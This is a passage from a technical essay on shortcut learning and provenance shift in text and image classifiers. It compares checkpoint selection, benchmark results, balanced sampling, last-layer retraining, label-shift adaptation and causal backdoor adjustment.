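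Oddly, the two-layer, two-head network never succeeded when the shortcut agreed only 50% of the time and so carried no information. Chou and Hoang base their explanation on the same shrinking gradients as in gradient starvation. Once the network is confident on the many sequences where the shortcut works, those sequences contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The few misleading sequences then dominate, with gradients roughly 9 to 17 times as large, and may push a capable network to find the true rule. This evidence is correlational because Chou and Hoang did not intervene on the gradients directly.

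The choice of checkpoint mattered a great deal in one version of the experiment. With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 runs reached perfect accuracy at some point, but 15 of them later fell back almost to the accuracy the shortcut gives. Oracle selection would have found those 15 solutions, which were lost by the last checkpoint.

The sum of five numbers determines the label exactly, so a network that learns this rule can fit the misleading examples without memorising any. Clinical notes are more ambiguous, and there may be no rule that fits all the rare ones. We should therefore not expect the same recoveries from BERT on hospital data.

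Training settings can also change the path. In *The Rich and the Simple* (2025), three-layer networks learned a task with complex core features and simpler shortcuts. Networks trained with Adam, which adapts the step size for each parameter, had higher test accuracy and represented the core features better than those trained with SGD. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) links higher learning rates to greater robustness to shortcuts. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) models training as a game between examples and concludes that small random batches favour core features in the long run, while training on all the data at once favours shortcuts.

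The starting point also matters. If the two-weight model began with a core weight of 0.5 and a shortcut weight of zero, its first checkpoint would be the core-only model with 84% accuracy, and training would then move away from it. BERT also starts from pretrained parameters rather than zero, though the layer that turns its features into a label is normally new. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a BERT run passes through a robust model, and Tan and colleagues' curves show this for only one combination of settings on each dataset.

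## Does the result hold on other benchmarks and with wider searches?

The result holds on some benchmarks but not others. In an image test that reverses a colour shortcut, the best ERM networks from a search over 20 settings were right only 30% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. In another image test, where the background matches the label in 95% of the training pictures, a wider search found ERM networks that were right about 85% of the time on the hardest combination of background and label. Much of the difference probably comes from how clear the genuine evidence is and how the researchers searched.

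Tan and colleagues scored the checkpoints from only one combination of hyperparameters per dataset. Other researchers have varied the hyperparameters, the checkpoint, or both.

### Searching over settings in DomainBed

In the first version of DomainBed, from 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared ordinary validation on the training domains with the oracle, using the same 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and each left-out domain. They ran the whole study three times and averaged the results, which are shown here for ERM.

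| Dataset | Ordinary validation | Oracle | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0% | 58.5% | +6.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0% | 98.1% | +0.1 |
| VLCS | 77.4% | 77.8% | +0.4 |
| PACS | 85.7% | 87.1% | +1.4 |
| Office-Home | 67.5% | 67.1% | −0.4 |
| Terra Incognita | 47.2% | 52.7% | +5.5 |
| DomainNet | 41.2% | 41.6% | +0.4 |
| Average | 67.0% | 68.9% | +1.9 |

Most of the gain came from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from four camera traps. Oracle selection hardly helped on the other five datasets. It did slightly worse on Office-Home, which can happen because the selection and the final score used different test images.

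The small average gain is weak evidence about provenance shift. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that in six of the seven datasets, the domain changes what the images look like but probably carries no information about how an image relates to its label. A network would therefore gain little from recognising the domain. Colored MNIST is the exception, and the choice of settings mattered more there.

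### When the colour link reverses

Each of Colored MNIST's three domains serves once as the test domain while the network trains on the other two. The oracle's whole gain on this dataset came from testing on the third domain, where the link between colour and label is the reverse of the one in training.

| Method and selection | Colour agrees 90% | Colour agrees 80% | Colour agrees 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
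| ERM, ordinary validation | 72.7% | 73.2% | 10.0% |
| ERM, oracle | 72.3% | 73.1% | 30.0% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, ordinary validation | 72.0% | 73.2% | 10.1% |
| Invariant risk minimisation, oracle | 72.7% | 72.8% | 65.2% |

With ordinary validation, ERM scored exactly what a network would score by looking only at the colour. Oracle hyperparameter selection tripled that score to 30%, still far below the 50% expected from guessing and the 75% that a network could reach by reading only the digit. This result agrees with Tan and colleagues' finding and extends it to a search over hyperparameter settings.

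The search covered only final checkpoints. An untrained network would probably have scored higher, at about 50%, but it would not have been a better model.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a training method that looks for features on which the same final classifier works best in every training domain. Its average on Colored MNIST rose from 51.8% to 70.2% with the oracle, so at least some of its 20 settings produced a network that relied mostly on the digit. Ordinary validation did not select those networks because colour alone is right about 85% of the time on held-back data from the two training domains, while the digit is right at most 75% of the time. Selecting networks by leaving out one training domain at a time didn't help either, as IRM then scored 10.0%.

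Selection can therefore make a large difference when the training method produces a robust candidate. This also matters when comparing methods. Tan and colleagues tested IRM too, but they chose its settings by validation WGA, so they could have missed a robust version in the same way.

The training data matter at least as much. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) adds a third training domain to Colored MNIST in two ways. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the new domain, accuracy on the reversed domain stayed very different from accuracy on the others. At 20% agreement, the gap narrowed sharply, and the standard deviation across domains fell to single digits.

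We can see why by averaging over the training domains, assuming they are equally large. In the first case, colour agrees with the label in (90 + 80 + 70) / 3 = 80% of the images, which still beats the digit's 75%. In the second case, colour agrees in only (90 + 80 + 20) / 3 ≈ 63%, so the digit is the better predictor. This should push ERM towards using the digit, regardless of how the checkpoint is chosen.

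### Choosing by the worst cell

The best results for plain ERM come from *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021), which searched settings and checkpoints together. The researchers tried 50 random settings of learning rate, weight decay and batch size for each method on four datasets. They ran each setting five times and chose both the setting and the epoch by worst-group accuracy on validation data. Their groups were cells, so the validation data needed attribute labels, such as the background behind each bird. On Waterbirds, where training lasted 360 epochs, they had up to 18,000 pairs of setting and epoch to choose from.

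ERM's accuracy in the worst cell averaged 73.5% over the four datasets. It fell 15.6 points, to 57.9%, when Idrissi and colleagues chose models by average validation accuracy instead. Changing the training method made less difference. GroupDRO, the best of the seven methods, averaged 80.5%, seven points above ERM's 73.5% under the same selection rule.

Waterbirds is the clearest counterexample to the general claim that selection cannot fix ERM. The background matches the label in 4,555 of its 4,795 training images, a stronger link than the 80:20 split in the 2026 experiment. Even so, the selected ERM networks averaged 85.5% accuracy on the worst cell. If only the frequency of each cell changes, their accuracy should stay at about 85% or more even when the link reverses completely.

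A likely reason is that the bird itself is clear evidence. Idrissi and colleagues started from a network that presumably already had useful features for birds, since it was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The low-noise version of the two-weight example behaves similarly.

SubpopBench (2023) reports much lower ERM scores on some of the same data. In their main comparison, Yang and colleagues assumed they had no attribute labels, even for validation, and selected models by their accuracy on the label they predicted worst.

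| Dataset | ERM in Idrissi and colleagues, chosen by worst cell | ERM in Yang and colleagues, chosen by worst label |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 85.5% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 79.7% | 57.6% |
| MultiNLI | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| CivilComments | 61.3% | 63.2% |

The two studies disagree by 16 points on Waterbirds and 22 on CelebA but hardly at all on the text datasets, although their versions of CivilComments differ in size. Selection probably explains part of the disagreement on images, but Yang and colleagues also tried only 16 settings. Published ERM scores on CelebA vary even more widely than the table shows. Pezeshki and colleagues report 40.4% for the same worst cell, about half of what Idrissi and colleagues obtained, so an ERM baseline is hard to interpret without knowing how it was tuned.

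Tan and colleagues also tuned by validation WGA, but apparently with sources as the groups. Choosing settings by accuracy on the worst of the four cells might have found better ERM models. The text results above suggest a modest gain at most, although neither text benchmark had the strong artificial link that Tan and colleagues created.

Idrissi and colleagues also describe a case where a robust solution exists but ERM misses it. They adapted a synthetic problem from Sagawa and colleagues with one core feature, one shortcut and 1,200 features of pure noise. A classifier using only the core feature would misclassify about one example in 100 billion. The shortcut has a correlation of 0.8 with the label, but its scale is four times as large, so gradient descent learns it faster.

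At its best iteration, again judged by validation accuracy in the worst group, ERM used the shortcut for the majority and the noise features to memorise the exceptions, and it did badly on the worst group in the test data. This result is much closer to what Tan and colleagues describe. It depends on the chosen scales but not on ambiguous labels.

### How much of the gain comes from unbalanced labels

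Yang and colleagues' comparison of stopping rules with an oracle also gives a clue to where the oracle's advantage comes from. The table lists the average shortfall, in percentage points, for each of six of their twelve datasets and marks those they classify as having unbalanced labels.

| Dataset | Unbalanced labels | Stop at best accuracy on the worst label | Stop at best overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
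| CheXpert | Yes | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes | Yes | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CelebA | Yes | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | Yes | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR | No | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| MetaShift | No | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Average | | 1.8 | 15.0 |

Choosing a checkpoint by overall accuracy hurt performance, especially on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. But the rule that almost matched the oracle uses only labels, not attributes. Most of the oracle's gain on these datasets therefore seems to come from avoiding checkpoints that do poorly on a rare label, which is a different problem from reliance on the data source.

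The rows support this reading. All four datasets with unbalanced labels lost at least 13.7 points when overall accuracy was used for selection, while the other two lost 5.1 and 1.9. MetaShift, a set of cat and dog pictures, is the only one of the six whose sole listed problem is a shortcut, and the oracle brought almost no improvement there. These figures are averages over runs that varied a lot, and six datasets are too few for a firm rule. Still, half of the examples in every dataset that Tan and colleagues used were positive, so their datasets lacked the label imbalance that was the largest source of improvement in SubpopBench.

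One result from SubpopBench does suggest that a better model may be possible. Tan and colleagues adapted one of their mortality datasets from this benchmark, and their models could barely rank patients of the same sex by risk. On MIMICNotes, the benchmark's own mortality task, ERM classified 80.4% of the worst cell correctly. Yang and colleagues had about 16,000 training examples, compared with about 2,200 in the 2026 experiment, and added no artificial link between sex and death. Their score suggests that the notes contain much more usable evidence than Tan and colleagues' models had learned. Those models may therefore have done poorly after the reversal because of the small training set as well as the shortcut.

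### When further training lowers OOD accuracy

Several large studies have found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually also have higher out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. If this pattern always held, validation on in-distribution data would be a good way to choose a model for any shift.

Teney and colleagues looked for exceptions in Camelyon17, a benchmark from the WILDS collection in which a network classifies images of tissue by whether they contain a tumour. The OOD images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. The researchers retrained only the last layer of ten pretrained networks, with ten random seeds for one to ten epochs, which gave 1,000 ERM classifiers.

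For nearly every pretrained network, training for more epochs raised accuracy slightly on familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The in-distribution differences were so small that the pattern was sometimes visible only on close inspection. To cover more of the range, Teney and colleagues trained another 24,000 classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. Across these classifiers, OOD accuracy first rose along with in-distribution accuracy and then fell.

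Earlier studies missed the inverse relation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy because of how they sampled their models. When Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten epochs and plotted all ten networks together, the relation disappeared. The models instead formed a vertical line, with similar in-distribution accuracy but very different OOD accuracy.

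They found inverse relations between in-distribution and OOD accuracy on four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, where the relation appeared both for fully fine-tuned networks and for classifiers on frozen features. On another, a small version of BERT assigned research abstracts to 172 subject categories, and the test abstracts came from a different period than the training abstracts. They recorded every epoch in those experiments, and the epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy was often not the one with the best OOD accuracy.

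Selecting a checkpoint on shifted data would help in such cases. But even the best checkpoint may perform much worse than a robust model, as it does in the two-weight example. Camelyon17 also tests models on data from a hospital they were not trained on, so their failures need not come from a change in label rates at the training hospitals.

In a larger study, *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) tested whether image networks can recognise new combinations of familiar attributes. For example, a network trained on red cubes and blue balls might have to name the shape and colour of a blue cube. The researchers removed about 10% of the combinations of two attributes from the training data and tested the networks on those.

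Across more than 3,600 networks trained with a standard loss on five datasets, the checkpoint chosen by in-distribution validation averaged 9.26 points below the best test accuracy reached at any point in the same run. Validating on one extra held-out combination, which sounds closer to the real task, gave a slightly larger gap of 9.97 points.

This is direct evidence that an oracle can gain a lot by choosing among the checkpoints of one run. The 9.26 points include some luck, and we can't tell from the average whether the best checkpoints were good or just less bad. Camposampiero and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which models that do well on new combinations have usually underfitted the familiar ones.

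Their task is harder than provenance shift in one respect. A missing combination is like a cell with no training examples, so a developer can't use validation data to measure a model's accuracy there. After an 80:20 split, a developer can still measure accuracy in the rare cells without test labels.

### What an average OOD score can hide

ERM's 52.0% on Colored MNIST is the average of 72.7%, 73.2% and 10.0%. The network failed completely on the third domain, but the average alone could be mistaken for mediocre accuracy on all three. This failure is easy to find because the domains are labelled, whereas in most real datasets nobody knows in advance which examples to separate.

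Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a way to search for such examples. They trained hundreds or thousands of models per dataset and recorded which out-of-distribution examples each one got right. They then used an optimisation procedure called OODSelect to pick a subset of a given size on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to do worse. To check that the pattern held beyond those models, they measured it again on models not used in the search.

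The table gives the largest subset in each dataset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Dataset | OOD examples | Largest subset with an inverse relation | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
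| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For chest X-rays, the correlation between in-distribution and OOD accuracy was 0.86 over all the OOD images but −0.60 over the selected 55,000. The share of images with no finding was almost the same in the subset as in the full set (38% and 39%), so a change in the overall label rate can't explain the reversal. Certain conditions of the lining of the lungs were more common in the subset (68% compared with 61%).

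A search through so many images will turn up some odd subsets, so Salaudeen and colleagues ran several checks. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so the procedure had not simply collected difficult or mislabelled images. The inverse relation also held when the models used for the check had different types of architecture from those used for the search, although its strength changed.

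These checks are better evidence that the subsets exist than of any particular cause. A negative correlation shows that stronger models did relatively worse, but it doesn't measure how much worse or identify the shortcut. On the selected images, every model still beat chance for Camelyon17, but some were near or below chance for Terra Incognita.

An oracle that picks the checkpoint with the highest average OOD accuracy could choose a model that does worse on a large group of patients. Tan and colleagues appear to report results for the worst source, but this protects against the problem only partly, because each source also mixes different kinds of example.

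The share in the last column also roughly indicates how severely each benchmark tests reliance on shortcuts. In PACS, networks trained on photographs, paintings and cartoons have to recognise objects in sketches, and only 6% of the test images had the inverse relation. A method could do very well on PACS and still depend heavily on a shortcut that also works in sketches. Salaudeen and colleagues cite a separate 2025 theoretical paper by Salaudeen, Chiou, Weng and Koyejo, which suggests prioritising datasets where accuracy on the line does not hold.

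In SubpopBench, Yang and colleagues list shortcuts among the problems of Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and one set of chest X-rays, but not of the text datasets MultiNLI and CivilComments. That may be why ERM's scores on those two hardly depended on how researchers selected the model. Results on the original datasets therefore can't confirm or refute what Tan and colleagues found after building a strong link into the same texts.

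### Larger models

Most of these experiments used networks that are small by the standards of 2026. Within that range, changing the architecture did not reliably improve results on text. Yang and colleagues compared five BERT-like language models and found that basic BERT was already competitive. For images, worst-group accuracy rose consistently as they moved pretraining from the usual ImageNet collection to a larger version and then to an even larger dataset.

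Salaudeen and colleagues trained 710 models on CivilComments, including language models up to GPT-2 (2019). Almost half of the OOD comments had the inverse relation. The researchers also tried vision-language models, which can classify an image from a written description without further training. On the subsets where the ordinary networks had failed, the more accurate vision-language models again did better, with correlations between 0.62 and 1.00.

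Salaudeen and colleagues warn that this is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. The models had not trained on the benchmark's in-distribution data, so they could not have learned its particular shortcuts from it. Or they may have already seen all of the images, since many of the datasets are public.

A large language model that classifies clinical notes from instructions alone has not been trained on the pooled notes, so it has not learned from them that one hospital supplied mostly positive examples. A model fine-tuned on those notes could learn this, much as BERT did. Ding and colleagues worked with Llama 2 but did not search for a robust checkpoint. None of the benchmark studies above fine-tuned a large language model under provenance shift and scored its checkpoints after the link between source and label was reversed, so they don't show whether such a model would pass through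 a robust solution during training.

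## What improves accuracy when choosing a checkpoint does not?

Removing the link between source and label from the training data gave the most consistent improvement in Tan and colleagues' experiment. After the reversal, ERM averaged 57% worst-group accuracy (WGA) on the three datasets divided by source, while models trained on a balanced subset averaged 65%. On the three datasets divided by attribute, ERM averaged 38% and the models trained on a balanced subset averaged 62%. Other methods correct the trained model or its predictions instead of changing the training data. They can work because an ERM network often learns the genuine evidence about the label even when its predictions depend too heavily on the source.

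### The condition for robustness

Tan and colleagues state the goal as a condition on the model's predictions:

f(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of", so among notes with the same label, the prediction should not depend on the hospital. The 90/40 model from the earlier example breaks this condition, because its accuracy on positive notes differs between the hospitals. If a model had the same accuracy a₊ on positive notes from both hospitals, and the same accuracy a₋ on negative notes from both, its overall accuracy would be

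P(Y=1) × a₊ + P(Y=0) × a₋.

This formula doesn't include the hospitals' own rates, so swapping those rates doesn't change its result. Overall accuracy can still change if the overall share of positive notes changes.

A model can meet the condition and still label more notes positive at one hospital than at the other. A perfect classifier would label 80% of A's notes positive and 20% of B's, because those are the true rates. The condition also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since random guessing satisfies it.

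Tan and colleagues derive the independence condition from a stricter one called counterfactual invariance, which Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues defined in 2021. A model is counterfactually invariant if its prediction for a note would be the same had the note come from another hospital. Nobody can observe that other version of the note, but a developer with source labels can check the independence condition, which follows from counterfactual invariance under certain assumptions.

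The assumptions concern what causes what. If the label influences the text, as when a patient's drug use leads a clinician to write about it, the condition follows. If the text influences the label, as when a reader judges whether a comment is toxic, the proof needs two more assumptions. Once the source is known, only the parts of the text that the source doesn't affect may bear on the label, and moving an example to another source must not change its label. A hidden cause of both source and label, such as how ill a patient is, can undermine the proof in this second case. When it does, the right goal is f(X) ⊥ Z, without conditioning on the label.

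Some features of a text may also indicate both the label and the source, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. A mention of a urine drug test, for example, might suggest both drug abuse and a pain clinic. A model that ignored everything typical of the clinic would lose some evidence of drug abuse.

### Balanced sampling

Balanced sampling changes the training data so that a model gains nothing by recognising the source. The first step is to count the notes in each cell. In the two-hospital example, the two common cells have 400 notes each and the two rare cells have 100. If source and label were independent and the totals stayed the same, every cell would have 250. Each note therefore needs a weight of

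P(Y) × P(Z) / P(Y, Z),

which is 0.25 / 0.4 = 0.625 in the common cells and 0.25 / 0.1 = 2.5 in the rare ones.

Developers can get the same proportions by resampling. Upsampling repeats notes from the rare cells until all four cells have 400, which turns 1,000 notes into 1,600 training examples. Downsampling removes notes at random from the common cells until all four have 100, which leaves 400 notes. Either way, half of each hospital's notes are positive. The developer then trains by ERM as usual. In the two-weight model, the shortcut's weight would stay at zero throughout training.

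The table gives average per-source WGA after the reversal for the most successful methods in Tan and colleagues' comparison. LISA mixes pairs of training examples, and DFR retrains only the network's last layer.

| Dataset | ERM | Upsampling | Downsampling | LISA | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAC | 83% | 87% | 87% | 87% | 85% |
| MIMIC-Location | 37% | 47% | 47% | 42% | 35% |
| HateSpeech | 51% | 58% | 61% | 56% | 58% |
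| Average, source datasets | 57% | 64% | 65% | 62% | 60% |
| MIMIC-SubpopBench | 28% | 46% | 51% | 47% | 37% |
| MultiNLI | 36% | 56% | 63% | 64% | 60% |
| Civilcomments | 51% | 67% | 72% | 67% | 58% |
| Average, attribute datasets | 38% | 56% | 62% | 60% | 52% |

Both kinds of resampling beat ERM on all six datasets. The gains on the attribute datasets are several times the standard deviation between runs, while the four-point gain on SHAC is less certain. Selecting the balanced models required no labels from after the reversal. We don't have the best OOD score from each ERM run, so we can't tell how much oracle selection among ERM checkpoints would have narrowed the gap.

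Downsampling did at least as well as upsampling with much less data. On SHAC it would have kept about 520 of the 1,300 training notes. A likely reason is that upsampling shows the network each rare note four times as often, which makes those notes easier to memorise without learning a better rule. Sagawa and colleagues found that their reweighted large models failed in this way, and that removing examples from the common groups could work instead.

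LISA probably benefits from balancing too. It blends two examples that have the same label but different sources, or the same source but different labels. A blend of two positive notes, one from each hospital, contains features of both hospitals. So does a blend of two negative notes, which means those features no longer indicate the label. Tan and colleagues cite Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024), who argue that LISA's gains may come from this implicit balancing and not from the blending itself.

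Balanced sampling can't supply evidence that the notes lack. On MIMIC-Location it still did worse than a coin toss. It also needs source labels for the training data. If the rates stay the same, it loses the accuracy the shortcut would have added, which is five points in the two-hospital example.

More sources make balancing harder. If a developer pooled 20 hospitals and cut all 40 cells to the size of the smallest, one cell with 10 notes would limit the training set to 400 notes. Equalising the label rates within each hospital would discard less data, because independence doesn't require hospitals of equal size. A continuous variable such as smoking intensity has no natural cells to balance, and Tan and colleagues regard that case as an open problem.

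### Why most other methods stayed close to ERM

The other 13 methods that Tan and colleagues tested averaged between 56% and 59% on the source datasets and between 34% and 42% on the attribute datasets. Many of them try to make a network learn features that are in some sense the same across sources. Several aim for something other than the independence condition, which may partly explain these results.

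DANN, for example, trains a second network to identify the source from the main network's internal features, and trains the main network to prevent this. MMD and CORAL penalise statistical differences between the two sources' features. But when 80% of one source's notes are positive and only 20% of the other's are, any feature that reveals the label must also differ between the sources, so removing all such differences would remove evidence about the label. CDANN avoids this conflict by taking the label into account when it compares sources, yet it averaged only 56% and 38%, so the conflict can't fully explain the low accuracy.

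IRM requires one final classifier that suits every source. A model that recognises the hospital and predicts an 80% chance of a positive label at A and 20% at B already meets this requirement, because each prediction is the best available for that hospital without using the note's content. IRM could do better on Colored MNIST because the link between colour and label differed between the training domains, whereas here the shortcut is the domain itself.

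Tan and colleagues used sources as the groups in GroupDRO. With those groups, GroupDRO would not have discouraged the pure shortcut in the two-hospital example, because that shortcut is equally accurate at both hospitals. GroupDRO's 57% average on the source datasets is therefore not evidence against the version that uses cells as groups, which did best in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison.

As with IRM on Colored MNIST, validation at the original rates may have missed better versions of these methods, because a setting that suppressed the shortcut could have scored lower than one that left it in place.

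### What an ERM model has already learned

The ranking scores suggest that balanced sampling mainly changes how a model uses the source and does less to improve how well it uses the text. The table shows AUPRC after the reversal, within each source and pooled across sources.

| Training data | Source datasets, within | Source datasets, pooled | Attribute datasets, within | Attribute datasets, pooled |
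|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ERM) | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Upsampled | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Downsampled | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

ERM ranked examples within a source about as well as the balanced models did. It fell behind only when it had to rank examples from different sources together, and the gap was largest on the attribute datasets.

A fixed adjustment for each source would produce this pattern. Suppose the wording of a note from hospital B is ten times as common in positive notes as in negative ones. A model that has learned B's original odds of 1:4 multiplies them by ten and gets 10:4, or a 71% chance that the note is positive. A note from hospital A with uninformative wording gets A's original odds of 4:1, or 80%. The model therefore ranks the uninformative note above the one with strong evidence. After the swap, the correct probabilities are 20% for the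 note from A and 98% for the note from B.

The hospital adds 1.39 to the log-odds of every note from A and subtracts 1.39 from the log-odds of every note from B. This offset doesn't change how the notes rank within either hospital. If it were the only problem, a developer who knew each note's source could fix it by changing one number per hospital.

The scores don't prove that the offset is the only problem. Two models can have the same AUPRC and still rank individual notes differently. The downsampled models also trained on only 40% as much data, so similar ranking within sources could hide better features learned from fewer examples. On MIMIC-Location, all three approaches scored between 0.54 and 0.57 within sources, so there was little useful ranking for any correction to recover.

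### Retraining the last layer

Experiments on images give more direct evidence that ERM learns useful features but doesn't use them properly. Most layers of a neural network turn an input into a list of features, and the last layer weights these features to make a prediction. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) tested whether the problem lay in the features or the weights.

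Researchers trained networks on Waterbirds and tested them on both the original test images and copies with plain grey backgrounds. A network trained with the usual 95% match between bird and background got 73.8% of the worst group right on the original images and 93.7% on the grey ones. When every training image had the matching background, the scores were 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5% on the grey images, so the other two had learned to recognise the birds almost as well.

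Their correction, deep feature reweighting (DFR), has three steps:

1. Train the whole network by ERM on the original data.
2. Discard the last layer and keep all the others fixed.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each cell.

The third step is an ordinary logistic regression. Kirichenko and colleagues fit it on ten random balanced subsets of the validation set and averaged the weights. The groups in the table are cells, except in CivilComments, where the groups overlap.

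| Dataset | Worst group, ERM | Worst group, DFR | Average, ERM | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

The averages use the training proportions, so the last two columns show how much the correction lowers average accuracy if nothing shifts. The drop ranges from under one point on MultiNLI to nearly five on CivilComments.

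These results help explain how a training run can contain useful features but no robust checkpoint. Every checkpoint pairs its features with last-layer weights fitted to the original data, and choosing a checkpoint can't separate the two. Kirichenko and colleagues also point out that most methods use validation data with group labels only to choose hyperparameters, although the same data could directly improve the model.

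Sometimes the network has not learned the features that a new last layer would need. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated experiments by Shah and colleagues in which each input was a simple digit stacked above a harder image. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a new last layer could use the harder image almost as well as a network trained on the harder images alone. It could not do so when the digit always matched the label and the harder images were photographs of cars and trucks.

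DFR did less well under provenance shift. In Tan and colleagues' comparison, it raised WGA on MultiNLI from 36% to 60%, close to the result for downsampling, but slightly lowered WGA on MIMIC-Location. Tan and colleagues retrained the last layer on a balanced subset of the training data, although Kirichenko and colleagues had found that examples held out from the first stage work considerably better. A network that has memorised its training notes may produce unusually clear features for them, so a last layer retrained on those notes could learn weights that don't suit new notes. Held-out data would have been scarce, though, since a balanced subset of SHAC's validation set would contain only about 170 notes.

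### Adjusting predictions to the new rates

A model that satisfies the independence condition does not use the source even when the source is informative. In *Beyond Invariance*, Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022) instead update the source's effect on the prediction to match the new rates. Their method, test-time label-shift adaptation, needs unlabelled examples from after the shift.

The model first learns to predict the label and the source together, which gives a probability for each of the four cells. The correction divides each probability by that cell's share of the training data and multiplies it by the cell's new share:

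P_new(Y, Z | X) ∝ P_old(Y, Z | X) × P_new(Y, Z) / P_old(Y, Z).

Suppose a note is clearly from hospital A, but its wording gives no evidence about the label. The model gives a probability of 0.8 to "positive, A" and 0.2 to "negative, A". These groups made up 0.4 and 0.1 of the training data, so dividing each probability by its group's share gives 2 for both, as it should when the wording is uninformative. After the swap, the shares are 0.1 and 0.4. Multiplying by these new shares gives 0.2 and 0.8, so the note now has a 20% chance of being positive.

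Nobody knows the new shares in advance, so the method estimates them with the expectation–maximisation algorithm. It starts from the training shares, calculates corrected cell probabilities for every unlabelled note and averages them to get new estimates of the shares. It then repeats the calculation with the new estimates until they settle. This only works if the original probabilities are well calibrated, so Sun and colleagues first adjust them on validation data. They also train the model as if all cells were equally common, to stop it from relying on the shortcut while it learns its features.

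The researchers tested the method on Colored MNIST and on chest X-rays from CheXpert, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex. In both, the shortcut agreed with the label in 95% of the training images, and they varied this share from 0% to 100% across 21 test sets. ERM's scores fell steadily as the link weakened and reversed. Models designed to ignore the shortcut scored about the same on every test set. The adapted model matched them when there was no link and did better when the link was strong in either direction. Batches of 64 or 512 unlabelled images were enough to estimate the shares, and the larger batches gave results closer to those with the true shares.

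The gains were smaller and less consistent on standard benchmarks. On Waterbirds, where the largest cell makes up 73% of the training data and 39% of the test data, adaptation raised average accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2%. On CivilComments, it lowered average accuracy from 88.0% to 85.0%. The largest cell in CivilComments was more common in the test data than in the training data, which favoured ERM.

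A hospital could use this method because, unlike oracle checkpoint selection, it needs new notes but not their labels. It does need source labels in training, and it assumes that the notes within each cell stay the same. If a hospital changes its note template as well as its label rates, the estimated shares and every corrected prediction could be wrong.

### Backdoor adjustment

Backdoor adjustment averages over the possible sources instead of estimating new rates. It comes from causal inference, and Landeiro and Culotta adapted it for text classifiers. During training, the model receives the source as an extra input alongside the text. At prediction time, it calculates the probability of the label once for each source and averages the results, weighted by how common each source was in training:

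P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, z) × P(z).

A note with uninformative wording gets 80% when the extra input is set to hospital A and 20% when it is set to B, so the average is 50% wherever the note came from. This works only if the model learns the effect of the source through the extra input and not through the words. Ding and colleagues encouraged this by giving the extra input a value of 10 instead of 1. In a logistic regression that penalises large weights, a larger input can have the same effect with a smaller weight and therefore a smaller penalty.

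In the SHAC experiment, the training notes from Washington were more often positive than those from MIMIC. When more of the positive test notes came from MIMIC, the adjustment eventually improved AUPRC by 0.02 to 0.04 for models that record which words appear, and by 0.04 to 0.06 for models built on Sentence-BERT, which turns a text into a list of numbers. When the shift went the other way, the adjusted models did worse by 0.01 to 0.02. That loss is unsurprising, because the link between source and label was then even stronger than in training, so using it helped.

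In one setting of the companion study by Ding and colleagues, the adjustment reduced the slope of the decline in Sentence-BERT's scores under the shift from 0.035 to 0.005. It also helped models built on Llama 2, but less.

These models learned only a simple classifier on top of fixed features. When Tan and colleagues applied the adjustment to a fully fine-tuned BERT, the results were much weaker.

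| Dataset | ERM | Backdoor adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| SHAC | 83% | 52% |
| Civilcomments | 51% | 38% |
| MultiNLI | 36% | 33% |
| HateSpeech | 51% | 53% |
| MIMIC-SubpopBench | 28% | 39% |

Tan and colleagues left the method out of their main comparison because its inventors did not design it for fine-tuned networks, and they ran it only with default settings. A network that can recognise the hospital from the text gains little from the extra input, so averaging over that input may leave the shortcut in place. That could explain a lack of improvement, but not a loss of 31 points on SHAC. An untuned learning rate is probably not the main cause, because ERM reached 85% there with default settings. Tan and colleagues still suggest the adjustment when there is too little data to subsample, and its results with simple classifiers support that advice better than its results with BERT.

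### Subtracting the effect of the source

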